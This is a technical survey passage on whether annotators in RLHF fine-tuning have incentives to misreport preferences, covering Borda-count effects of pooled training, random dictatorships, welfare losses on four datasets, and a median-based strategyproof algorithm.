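The result does not hold in several special cases. Bergemann and Morris mention common interests, certain symmetric or separable preferences, and goods that matter only to the person who receives them, a case Sushil Bikhchandani analyzed in 2006. The last case is little help in fine-tuning, because everyone uses the same model. The theorem also covers only deterministic rules, and this limit may matter more. If the alternatives are individual responses, a trained policy is a lottery over them, and the theorem does not rule out every training rule that shifts probability gradually as reports change. It does apply to a developer who uses annotators' evidence to choose outright between two finished models.

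Weakening the guarantee can help, but not always. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which a non-constant rule succeeds if honesty only has to be best given what the mechanism itself discloses about the others. But Lopomo and colleagues report that three of the same economists showed in 2012 that the impossibility extends to $\varepsilon$-contamination. So when evidence has several dimensions, requiring the guarantee to hold under even small errors in the designer's estimate of beliefs can be too demanding.

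### What a detail-free rule still assumes

A mechanism that uses no estimate of beliefs still depends on other assumptions. All the theorems based on known payoff types assume that people know their own tastes or signals, that they understand the rules, and that the designer has correctly described how tastes and signals translate into utility. Ex post IC also assumes that the other participants are honest. None of the inequalities covers groups of annotators who agree to lie together, because each applies to only one person's deviation.

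The designer also has to consider whether participants can see others' moves before making their own. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies mechanisms in which some of them may. A first-price auction can lose its efficiency this way, because a bidder who sees a rival's low bid can win by bidding slightly more, even if they value the item less. An equilibrium is leakage-proof if nobody uses leaked information. Ex post equilibria with randomization may not be leakage-proof, but those without it always are, which is some reassurance for a developer whose annotators can see earlier labels.

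With interdependent values, the payments themselves contain an estimate. In the example of the drug warning, the designer needs to know $\gamma$ to compute both $x$ and the charges. If it uses $\hat\gamma$ instead, and everyone else is honest, annotator $i$'s best report becomes

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + (\gamma - \hat\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j.$$

If the designer underestimates $\gamma$ by 0.05, an annotator facing ten others whose signals average 0.5 benefits from overstating their own signal by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is immune to errors about beliefs, but this error about values gives the annotator a reason to misreport regardless of what they believe about anyone else.

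With private values the payments need no such parameter, but the developer still has to learn each person's values. In the theorems, people report their payoff types directly and the mechanism acts on those reports, whereas in RLHF it acts on a reward model fitted to people's labels. A proof that people do best by reporting their values honestly extends to honest labeling only if the fitting recovers those values correctly, and pooled training does not estimate each person's values separately.

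## Pooled training as a vote among annotators

Pooled training turns many people's labels into one model, so it amounts to a voting rule, though nobody deliberately chose it. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether this rule rewards lying. Both are correct, because they make different assumptions about how the trained model picks its responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport, while Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training with error-free labels is strategyproof.

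### Ranking responses by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues study "hidden context", anything that affects people's labels but is not an input to the reward model. In pooled training, the annotator's identity is hidden context. They show that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to labels from people who disagree ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate.

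Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of labels that favor response $a$ over response $c$. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) \;=\; \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c) \qquad \text{for every response } a.$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s Borda score, averaged over annotators. A response with a higher reward has a larger sum on the left, so the rewards are in the same order as the Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged and keeps the reward of a response that never wins from falling without limit.

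The point about misreporting comes from the literature on voting, where it is well known that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. Suppose three annotators each label all six pairs of four responses. Ana's true ranking is A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. With honest labels, B wins 8 comparisons, A wins 7, C wins 3 and D wins none, so B gets the highest reward. If Ana instead labels C and D as better than B, B's total drops to 6 and her favorite, A, gets the highest reward with 7 wins, though neither false label involves A.

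Honest labels can also produce a poor ranking, because Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, six annotators in ten value response $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nine in ten value $b$ at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values $c$ at 2. Response $a$ has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet $b$ has the highest Borda score, because nine annotators in ten prefer $b$ to $c$ and only six in ten prefer $a$ to $c$.

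No other way of fitting the rewards would solve this in general. Suppose half the annotators think $b$ is better than $a$ by 3 and half think it is worse by 1. If they label without error, their labels split evenly. The labels would also split evenly if half thought $b$ was better by 1 and half thought it was worse by 3, but $b$ has the higher average utility in the first case and $a$ has it in the second. Pooled training does rank responses by average utility when disagreement looks like random noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each.

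The same thing happens when annotators apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 4 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for the model trained on both kinds of labels. Their proposed method estimates a distribution of scores for each response, which reveals disagreement, and judges responses by the low end of that distribution. One version cut the rate to 13 percent, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. The method was not designed to give annotators an incentive to label honestly.

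### What a model does on average

Wojtowicz and colleagues look at a model's average effect on people instead of its ranking of responses. In their setup, the deployed model faces queries, each of which offers two possible responses. A list of numerical features describes every response, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two responses' features in query $z$. Person $n$ gains $\alpha_z^\top\theta_n$ from the first response compared with the second. A model with parameter $\theta$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$. Compared with a coin flip, its average value to person $n$ is

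$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z^\top\theta_n\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big] = \theta_n^\top\psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The second step works because a person's tastes $\theta_n$ are the same in every query, so they can be factored out of the average. The vector $\psi(\theta)$ is the model's impact, meaning how much more of each feature it delivers than choosing by coin flip would. If a model makes answers 20 words longer on average, someone who values each extra word at $-0.01$ loses 0.2 in welfare. The choice probabilities depend on $\theta$ in a complicated way, but each person's welfare is linear in the impact, and so is social welfare, $\big(\sum_n w_n\theta_n\big)^\top\psi$.

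With finitely many queries, the achievable impacts form a convex polytope that is symmetric around zero, since reversing all of a model's choices reverses its impact. Each point in the polytope corresponds to exactly one model, apart from differences that no query would reveal. Finding the best model therefore means maximizing a linear function over the polytope. The best point is on the boundary, and its model always picks the response with the higher weighted total utility.

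Pooled training lands somewhere else. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favor the first response. At the best fit $\hat\theta$, the derivative of the loss is again zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z-\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\hat\theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\Big]=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z-\tfrac12\big)\,\alpha_z\Big],$$

provided that the queries in training and deployment have the same distribution. The last expression is also the impact of a much simpler procedure, which draws one of the query's annotators at random each time and does what that person says. The pooled model therefore gives everybody exactly the welfare that a randomly drawn annotator would.

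The pooled model and a randomly chosen annotator can behave differently on a given query. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe three responses where two thirds of the labels favor the first over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so the pooled model picks either response in a pair with equal probability, while a random annotator would pick the majority's choice two thirds of the time. Welfare is the same in both cases because the random annotator's departures from one half cancel around the cycle.

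Now suppose that labels are free of errors, so an honest annotator always names the response they prefer. On each query, Ana's label shifts the average in proportion to how often she labels that query, and the shift helps her only if she names the response she prefers. Honest labeling is therefore a dominant strategy, even without payments. As long as the weights do not depend on what people report, Ana does not need to know her own weight or anyone else's, because the weights do not affect which label is in her interest.

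### Why the same lie helps in one case and hurts in the other

Both results come from the same equation. If every response has its own feature, the condition in Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof becomes the Borda condition. The results differ because Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that, after the fitting, training searches for the response with the highest reward, while Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses randomly between two responses, with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

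The other assumptions matter less here. The Borda theorem holds with or without label noise, as long as the same mix of annotators labels every pair. The strategyproofness result requires error-free labels, but the mix can vary from query to query.

Suppose Ana values the four responses at 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and users face each of the six pairs equally often. If the model always picks the response with the higher reward, Ana's two false labels raise her welfare, measured against coin flips, from 0.27 to 0.30, because they move A above B and change nothing else. If the model samples, the same labels lower her welfare from 0.28 to 0.20, because they take two wins from B and give them to C and D, which she likes less, while A gains none.

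Across many random pairs, the sampling model produces each response in proportion to its Borda score, so the ratio in the honest case is 7 to 8 to 3 to 0. Voting theorists call this the randomized Borda rule. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) traces it to work by Salvador Barberà that later authors repeatedly rediscovered. The rule belongs to a family that *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives as an example of strategyproof random rules. Always picking the response with the highest Borda score is a deterministic rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic rule that can select any of three or more alternatives is strategyproof only if one person dictates the result.

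Real training falls between these two cases, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ largely determines where. With two responses, equal odds in the reference model and $\lambda=1$, the closed-form policy is exactly Wojtowicz and colleagues' sampling rule. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 turns a two-to-one majority in error-free labels into odds of about a thousand to one. When the policy chooses among all four responses, again starting from equal odds, Ana's lie lowers her expected utility from 0.87 to 0.79 if $\lambda=1$. If $\lambda=0.1$, the lie raises her expected utility from 0.80 to almost 1, because the model switches from nearly always giving B to nearly always giving A.

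Even with a strong penalty, the proof does not cover a model that chooses among many responses at once. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) analyzes direct preference optimization (DPO) as a voting rule that returns probabilities. When the reference model is uniform and every annotator ranks all the responses, DPO's probabilities follow the Borda order. But they differ from those of a standard randomized Borda rule, and they violate two principles that such a rule satisfies: adding an annotator who ranks a response first should not make it less likely, and adding one who ranks it last should not make it more likely.

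The requirement that training and deployment queries match is just as important. Suppose annotators label all six pairs, but users only need a choice between A and B. Ana's false labels about C and D then do her no harm, because users never see those responses. Those labels raise the chance that a sampling model picks A over B from 33 to 61 percent.

A mismatch also changes the result when everyone is honest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of rewards fits people's choices perfectly, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses the developers sample. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' three-response example, $b$ comes first when all pairs are equally common, but $a$ would come first if nearly all the labels compared $a$ with $b$.

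### Consistency looks like strong feeling

Error-free labels are an extreme case. With Bradley-Terry noise, an annotator's consistency indicates how strongly they feel. Pooled training uses this information, so annotators have a reason to distort it.

In an example with one query and three annotators, two prefer A by 0.1 and one prefers B by 1.0. Choosing A over B changes total utility by $-0.8$, so a model that picks A with probability $P$ has welfare of $-0.8\,(P-\tfrac12)$ relative to a coin flip. Always picking B is best and yields $+0.40$. With error-free labels, the pooled model acts like a randomly chosen annotator and picks A two thirds of the time. Its welfare is about $-0.13$, worse than a coin flip, because each annotator's vote counts equally regardless of how strong the preference is.

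With honest Bradley-Terry noise, the two annotators who prefer A name it only 52 percent of the time, while the third names B 73 percent of the time. A then gets 44 percent of the labels, and welfare is $+0.05$. But each annotator would do better by always naming their favorite. An annotator who prefers A would raise the chance of A by 16 percentage points and their own welfare by about 0.016. The annotator who prefers B would gain about 0.09. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every query, a person always gains by labeling as if their preferences were stronger than they are, whatever the others do, and gains more by exaggerating more. If all three always name their favorite, the model again acts like a randomly chosen annotator, and welfare falls to $-0.13$.

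Matters are more extreme if the policy always picks the response with the higher fitted reward:

| How the three annotators label | Model samples | Model picks the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, with Bradley-Terry noise | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Always naming their favorite | −0.13 | −0.40 |

When annotators label honestly but with some noise, A receives less than half of the labels, so the maximizing model always picks B, which is the best outcome. But if a single annotator always names A, its share rises to 60 percent and the model picks A. That annotator gains 0.1, and the one who prefers B loses 1.0. Even with honest labels, the model picks B only if the gaps are small. If every gap were twenty times as large, honest labels would be more consistent, A would receive 59 percent of them, and the model would pick A.

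It is debatable whether annotators who always name their favorite response are lying. Labeling instructions normally ask which response is better, and someone who answers that question carefully every time is doing what the developers want. The problem comes from treating consistent choices as a measure of how strong a preference is. Estimating a separate reward for each annotator does not by itself remove the problem, since annotators can manipulate those estimates too.

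Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the distance between the noisy pooled model and its error-free limit. If $\eta$ is the precision of the labels and $m_n$ is the smallest gap that annotator $n$ perceives on any query, that annotator's contribution to the distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta m_n}$. The bound is weak if an annotator is nearly indifferent on even one query. For a gap of 0.1, $\eta$ must exceed about 46 for $e^{-\eta m_n}$ to fall below 0.01.

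### Menus, votes and random dictators

A designer could deliberately choose a strategyproof rule instead of pooled training. The menu description of such rules is also exact in this setting, with impacts as the items on each person's menu, but it does not show how to build the menus. Listing all strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a finite set of alternatives.

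Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore turn to an easily constructed family of rules in which people in effect vote on each query. Each rule depends only on which response each person prefers, not on how strongly they prefer it. It sets the probability of each response so that an extra vote never makes that response less likely, and a response that gets every vote is always chosen. Majority rule qualifies, as does a two-thirds requirement with a coin flip when neither response reaches it. All such rules are unanimous by construction, and they are strategyproof because a false vote can never make the voter's preferred response more likely.

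A rule has the same average impact as a random dictatorship if it gives each response a probability equal to its weighted share of the votes, with the same weights on every query. Pooled training with error-free labels also has this impact when every annotator labels the same share of each query. A developer who wants a random dictatorship can train a single model instead of training one for each person and picking among them at random. The single model can have the required average impact, or come as close to it as the developer likes, because its random choice of response replaces the lottery.

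Classical voting theory leaves a narrower choice of rules. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) describes a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard, which implies that any random voting rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto efficient must be a random dictatorship. The theorem allows people to have any preferences over the alternatives. Assuming linear utilities rules out many of those preferences, which leaves room for rules such as majority voting on each query.

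Random dictatorships can lose nearly all of the available welfare. Suppose a model answers two kinds of query with yes or no, and Ana and Ben have equal weight. Compared with no, a yes is worth 11 to Ana on the first kind and 9 on the second. To Ben it is worth $-9$ on the first and $-11$ on the second. The best model says yes on the first kind and no on the second, for a net gain of 2 each time compared with the opposite answer. But Ana always wants yes and Ben always wants no, so a random dictatorship is a coin flip on both and captures none of this gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same idea to prove that, for any fixed weights in the lottery, some set of preferences gives a random dictatorship an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The proof assumes that more than one person counts toward welfare and that impacts can vary in at least two dimensions. They also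 show that the loss is at most proportional to the average distance between individual preferences and the social preference, so it is small when people largely agree.

Whoever controls the weights can steer the trained model. If developers could choose who labels each query, pooled training could reproduce the model whose parameter is the social preference $\sum_n w_n\theta_n$. At the ordinary pooled solution, giving slightly more weight to some labels would raise welfare and giving more to others would lower it, though these effects average to zero. Someone with other aims could also exploit the choice of annotators. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) raised the share of chatbot responses that a safety model flagged from 16 to 72 percent in one test, purely by choosing which honest annotators judged which responses. Strategyproofness does not protect against this,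 or against a pool of annotators that does not resemble the people the model serves.

Designers can also maximize social welfare while guaranteeing that no person's welfare falls below a chosen floor, as Wojtowicz and colleagues show. The solution is another weighted sum of preferences, with extra weight for the people the floor protects. Similar constraints can limit how much including one person lowers everyone else's welfare, or let people accept a loss in proportion to the public benefit. These rules use the reported strength of people's preferences, so they generally give annotators a reason to exaggerate.

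### Losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare a random dictatorship loses in practice, using people's choices from four earlier projects. Participants had chosen between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between outcomes of trolley problems, and between language-model responses. The language-model dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,387 annotators after the researchers dropped those with fewer than 20 responses. The researchers fitted a linear preference vector to each person's choices, then compared a random dictatorship in which everyone has equal weight with the model that maximizes total welfare.

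| Dataset | Features | Average majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The margin is the gap between the majority's and the minority's share, so 0.60 corresponds to an average split of 80 to 20. Losses are larger where people are more evenly divided, as the theory suggests, and none is close to the worst case. Pooled training would still lose about as much if everyone labeled equally often and very consistently.

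In the Community Alignment dataset, the three main rules (pooled training, the random dictatorship and welfare maximization) each left some annotators worse off than coin flips would have. A welfare floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. When choices were very consistent, the random dictatorship gave the least variation in welfare from person to person in all four datasets.

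These percentages measure how much is lost by using a strategyproof rule when everyone's preferences are already known. The researchers did not observe anyone trying to manipulate a model, and they treated the fitted preferences as the true ones. That assumption is generous for the trolley problems. In a test on 200 participants, the linear model predicted 60 percent of held-out choices correctly, but its log loss was 1.0, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every choice a 50 percent probability.

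The researchers also checked whether linear utilities were too simple by adding a squared term for each feature. The squared terms clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where they helped for 56 of 77 people. For Community Alignment, the squared terms raised accuracy from 74.5 to 77.3 percent but worsened the log loss. If the quadratic version were correct, a developer who maximized welfare using the linear version would lose at most 4 percent of the welfare in any of the four datasets. This test cannot detect preferences that depend on something the features leave out. For Community Alignment, the researchers compressed each response into 15 features and do not claim that 15 are enough.

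They also assumed that the queries in each dataset were the ones the model would face in use. Both the welfare figures and the incentive result depend on the real distribution of queries, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

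## Taking the median of estimated rewards

A developer who records which annotator gave each label can fit a separate reward function for each person and then choose how to combine them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what annotators could gain by lying to such a developer. They consider payments impractical in many applications, so they look for a method that works without them.

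In their model, each of $k$ annotators labels $n$ pairs of responses. As in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, rewards are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, such as length and formality, so annotator $i$ values response $a$ to prompt $s$ at $\theta_i^\top\phi(s,a)$. But here the developer has to estimate each $\theta_i$ from a limited number of noisy Bradley-Terry labels. A dishonest annotator labels the pairs as someone with different tastes would.

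### How one annotator can steer the total

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to add them up and train for the highest total. Suppose response $a$ has features $(0.5, 0.5)$ and response $b$ has features $(0.75, 0)$. Ana cares only about the first feature, with tastes $(1,0)$, and Ben only about the second, with tastes $(0,1)$. Response $a$ has the higher total, 1 to 0.75, and gives Ana 0.5. But if Ana labels as if her tastes were $(1,-1)$, the reported total for $a$ falls to 0.5. The developer then trains for $b$, which gives Ana 0.75 and Ben nothing. Rescaling everyone's taste vector to the same length would not prevent this, because $b$ would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

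MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off annotator, can be manipulated by the same lie. If Ben's tastes are $(0.5, 0.5)$, honest labels lead to $a$, which gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each. When Ana claims to dislike the second feature, she appears to get nothing from $a$, so the method switches to $b$, which she prefers. If the model can randomize, it outputs $b$ four times in seven, which still raises Ana's reward from 0.5 to about 0.64.

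A single liar can also do damage far out of proportion to their share of the vote. Suppose ten annotators each value the first of three features at 0.1, Ana values the second at 1, and nobody cares about the third, which might be the number of bullet points. Response $a$ has features $(0.99, 0, 0)$ and response $b$ has $(0, 0.1, 0.995)$. With honest labels, $a$ totals 0.99 and $b$ totals 0.1. But if Ana labels as if she valued only bullet points, at 1, $b$ wins by 0.995 to 0.99. Ana's reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the annotators' total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the remaining welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero. This example depends on the other ten using only a tenth of the scale available to Ana, and here rescaling would stop the lie from working.

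### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with only about $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule.

An election with any number of candidates can be turned into a training problem with a single prompt and one response for each candidate. Each response has its own feature, so linear rewards can express any tastes. Each voter becomes an annotator who values their favorite response at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at close to 0. The candidate whose response the trained model gives wins the election. If annotators can't gain by lying about their preferences in training, voters can't gain by lying in this election.

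If the method never randomizes, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one annotator dictates the result or the method only ever selects from at most two responses. A dictator's favorite may be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The dictator's favorite then yields a total reward of 1, while the second choice would have yielded almost $k$. A method limited to two responses does even worse when all annotators agree that two other responses are the best, because its total reward is then close to zero.

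Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Allan Gibbard's extension of the theorem, which they describe as allowing only lotteries over dictatorships and rules confined to a fixed pair of responses. Suppose each of $k$ annotators has a different favorite, but all have the same second choice, $b$. Always choosing $b$ would yield a total of almost $k$, while any other response yields about 1. A dictator never picks $b$, and if many responses could be the shared second choice, there is at least one that the rules confined to pairs almost never pick. With ten annotators, a strategyproof method therefore gets about 1 out of a possible 10 here.

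Gibbard's theorem also allows a rule that tosses a coin between one person's top two choices, and this rule would choose $b$ half the time. The proof does not address this rule. But the rule does no better than a dictatorship if each annotator has several almost-tied favorites that all rank above $b$.

The $1/k$ limit holds even when the developer knows everyone's tastes exactly, so more labels would not improve it. A better guarantee requires restricting what people can want or what the model can do.

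### Why the median resists exaggeration

The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, where the possible outcomes lie on a line and each person prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal point. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2025) credits the economist Duncan Black with the rule of choosing the median ideal point. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that generalized versions of this rule are strategyproof even against groups who coordinate their lies. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) identifies this result as the starting point for much of the work on honest reporting without money.

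Suppose three people's ideal points are 2, 3 and 7, so the median is 3. If the person at 7 reports 100, the median stays at 3, and if they report a number below 3, the median moves further from 7. If the developer used the mean instead, honest reports would give 4, and the person at 7 could raise the outcome to 7 by reporting 16.

People seem to respond to this difference. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under ordinary least squares, which generalizes the mean, than under a strategyproof way of fitting a line. The paper also mentions that store managers at the clothing company Zara often inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce.

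Using the median instead of the mean can increase squared error, and Huang and colleagues calculate by how much for people who each want a fitted line's prediction for their own case to be close to their true value. When the developer fits a single number, the median's total squared error is at most twice that of the mean. With $d$ coefficients, the best strategyproof rule has up to $d+1$ times the error of least squares, and drawing a strategyproof rule at random can't improve on that factor. If honesty only has to be best on average over the rule's own randomness, the factor drops below 2 for any $d$ when people care about the absolute size of the error, but stays at $d+1$ when they care about its square. None of these factors carries over directly to fine-tuning, where annotators care about the whole policy rather than one prediction.

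### From medians to policies

With several features, a developer can take the median of each coordinate of the taste vectors separately. Moulin's result does not apply directly to this method, because annotators care about what the resulting model does rather than how close the median is to their own tastes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about $z_\pi$, the vector of average features that policy $\pi$ delivers. They assume that the achievable vectors form a hyperrectangle, a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. If the box is $[-1,1]^d$, the model can deliver any average amount of each feature between $-1$ and $1$, regardless of the amounts of the others.

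The best policy for a taste vector $\mu$ then sets each feature to 1 if $\mu_j$ is positive and to $-1$ if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, and with an odd number of annotators the median is positive exactly when most of them like the feature. If the developer knew everyone's tastes, the method would therefore be a majority vote on each feature, and honesty would be a dominant strategy. The developer also wouldn't need to put annotators' rewards on a common scale, because making one annotator's rewards ten times larger wouldn't change the result.

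The algorithm, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), adapts this idea to estimated tastes:

1. For each annotator, find the taste vector $\hat\theta_i$ that makes their labels most likely.
2. Draw a confidence set $C_i$ around it, large enough to contain the true $\theta_i$ with high probability.
3. Pick one vector from every annotator's set and take the median of each coordinate. Collect all the medians that can arise in this way.
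4. Score each policy by its average reward under the worst of these medians.
5. Train for the policy with the highest score.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid,

$$C_i = \Big\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_i)^\top \Sigma_i\,(\theta-\hat\theta_i)} \le f\Big\}, \qquad \Sigma_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the difference in features between the two responses in annotator $i$'s $j$-th pair, and $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The set is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed. Scoring by the worst case is a common precaution when learning from fixed data. It keeps the policy away from responses that look good only because the labels contain little information about them.

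### Covering every policy

The main incentive result limits what any annotator can gain by lying, whatever the others report. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gain}_i \;\le\; \text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_{\pi}\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per annotator halves the bound on what an annotator can gain by lying, although the constant grows quickly with the range of the rewards. The bound holds because an annotator can't do better than when the algorithm estimates their true preferences exactly. Lying can therefore gain them at most what they would lose to estimation error if they were honest. This loss is small because the algorithm can estimate a like as a dislike only if the preference is weak.

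The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if some achievable policy produces a combination of features that annotator $i$'s comparisons barely cover. It therefore depends on every achievable policy, whereas results on learning from fixed data usually require good coverage only of the best policy.

Suppose the longer response in each of Ana's pairs was usually also the more formal one, so that

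$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The coverage term is about 1.03 for a policy of long, formal answers and 4.47 for one of long, informal answers. If the best policy is long and formal, Ana's labels are enough to find it. But other annotators' reports, or a lie by Ana, could lead to long, informal answers, and her labels give little information about how she would value those. A guarantee that holds whatever anyone reports has to use the larger number, and making up for the weaker coverage would take 19 times as many comparisons. If honesty only had to be best when the others are honest, coverage of the policy that results from honest reports would be enough. Annotators can't manipulate $\kappa_i$, because it depends on which pairs the developer shows them and not on their labels.

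Pairs like Ana's also reveal a gap in the proof in the March 2025 version of the paper. The proof treats features one at a time, which is valid if every confidence set is a box. But an ellipsoid tilts when features vary together, and then the worst case for one feature depends on the other. Suppose the algorithm knows that Ana's tastes are $(0.1, 0.9)$ and Carla's are $(-1,-1)$, while Ben's confidence set is a thin ellipse running from $(1,-0.5)$ to $(-0.3, 0.9)$. If Ana is honest, no policy has a positive worst-case score, so the algorithm leaves both features at zero. If she claims $(1, 0.9)$, it sets them to about 1 and 0.93, and her reward rises from 0 to about 0.94. The algorithm made no error about Ana's tastes, so her own $\kappa$ cannot limit this gain. Replacing each ellipsoid with a box large enough to contain it would restore the argument but make the algorithm more cautious.

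### Exaggeration as insurance

Even with one feature, estimation error gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three annotators value a feature at $-0.2$, $+0.5$ and $-0.6$. The first annotator's value is the median, so with accurate estimates the model minimizes the feature and that annotator gets $0.2$. If the developer mistakenly estimates the first value as $+0.1$, the median becomes positive, the model maximizes the feature, and the first annotator gets $-0.2$.

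With 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of the feature, the standard error of the first annotator's estimate is about 0.2. If we ignore the confidence sets and assume that the developer estimates the other two annotators' values correctly, the first annotator's estimate has the wrong sign about 16 percent of the time, which leaves the annotator worse off by 0.06 on average. If the annotator instead labels as if the value were $-0.8$, the decision almost never goes against them. With 400 comparisons, the risk of a wrong sign falls to about 2 percent, and the annotator gains less than 0.01 by exaggerating.

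Pessimism strengthens an annotator's motive to exaggerate. With 100 comparisons, a 95 percent confidence interval around a perfectly accurate estimate of $-0.2$ runs from about $-0.59$ to $0.19$. Because the interval contains zero, either raising or lowering the feature could be harmful, so the algorithm leaves it at zero and the annotator gets 0 instead of 0.2. Labeling as if the value were $-0.8$ moves the whole interval below zero, so the algorithm lowers the feature.

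In this example the insurance also benefits the group, whose values add up to $-0.3$. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that annotators never gain by reversing the sign of a taste, and that exaggerating a taste in its true direction can't make the final policy worse. But under pooled training, a small welfare gain became a loss when everyone exaggerated.

### Majorities and averages

If annotators are honest, the welfare guarantee is that average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

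$$\text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{const}\cdot k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\sqrt{z_{\pi^*}^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_{\pi^*}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest welfare. Here only coverage of the best policy matters. The part that shrinks with $k$ is meant to account for using the median in place of the mean, and the rest accounts for errors in the estimated tastes.

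Because the bound multiplies the estimation error by $k$, keeping that part of it constant with ten times as many annotators would require each of them to label a hundred times as many pairs. The factor of $k$ seems to be a product of the proof, which replaces the estimates with the true tastes one annotator at a time and adds up the changes. If every estimate of a coordinate is within 0.1 of the true value, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many annotators there are. The factor remains even when all annotators have identical tastes, although adding annotators should do no harm in that case.

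The part that shrinks with $k$ is more of a problem, because the proof assumes that the median of many annotators' tastes approaches the population's mean. That is true of symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose 60 percent of people value a feature at $+1$ and 40 percent at $-2$. The mean is $-0.2$, so the best policy minimizes the feature and yields an average of $+0.2$. The median is $+1$, so the algorithm maximizes the feature and yields $-0.2$, and adding annotators does not change this. Kleine Buening and colleagues say in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version that the algorithm converges to the best policy as annotators and samples increase, but for this population it does not.

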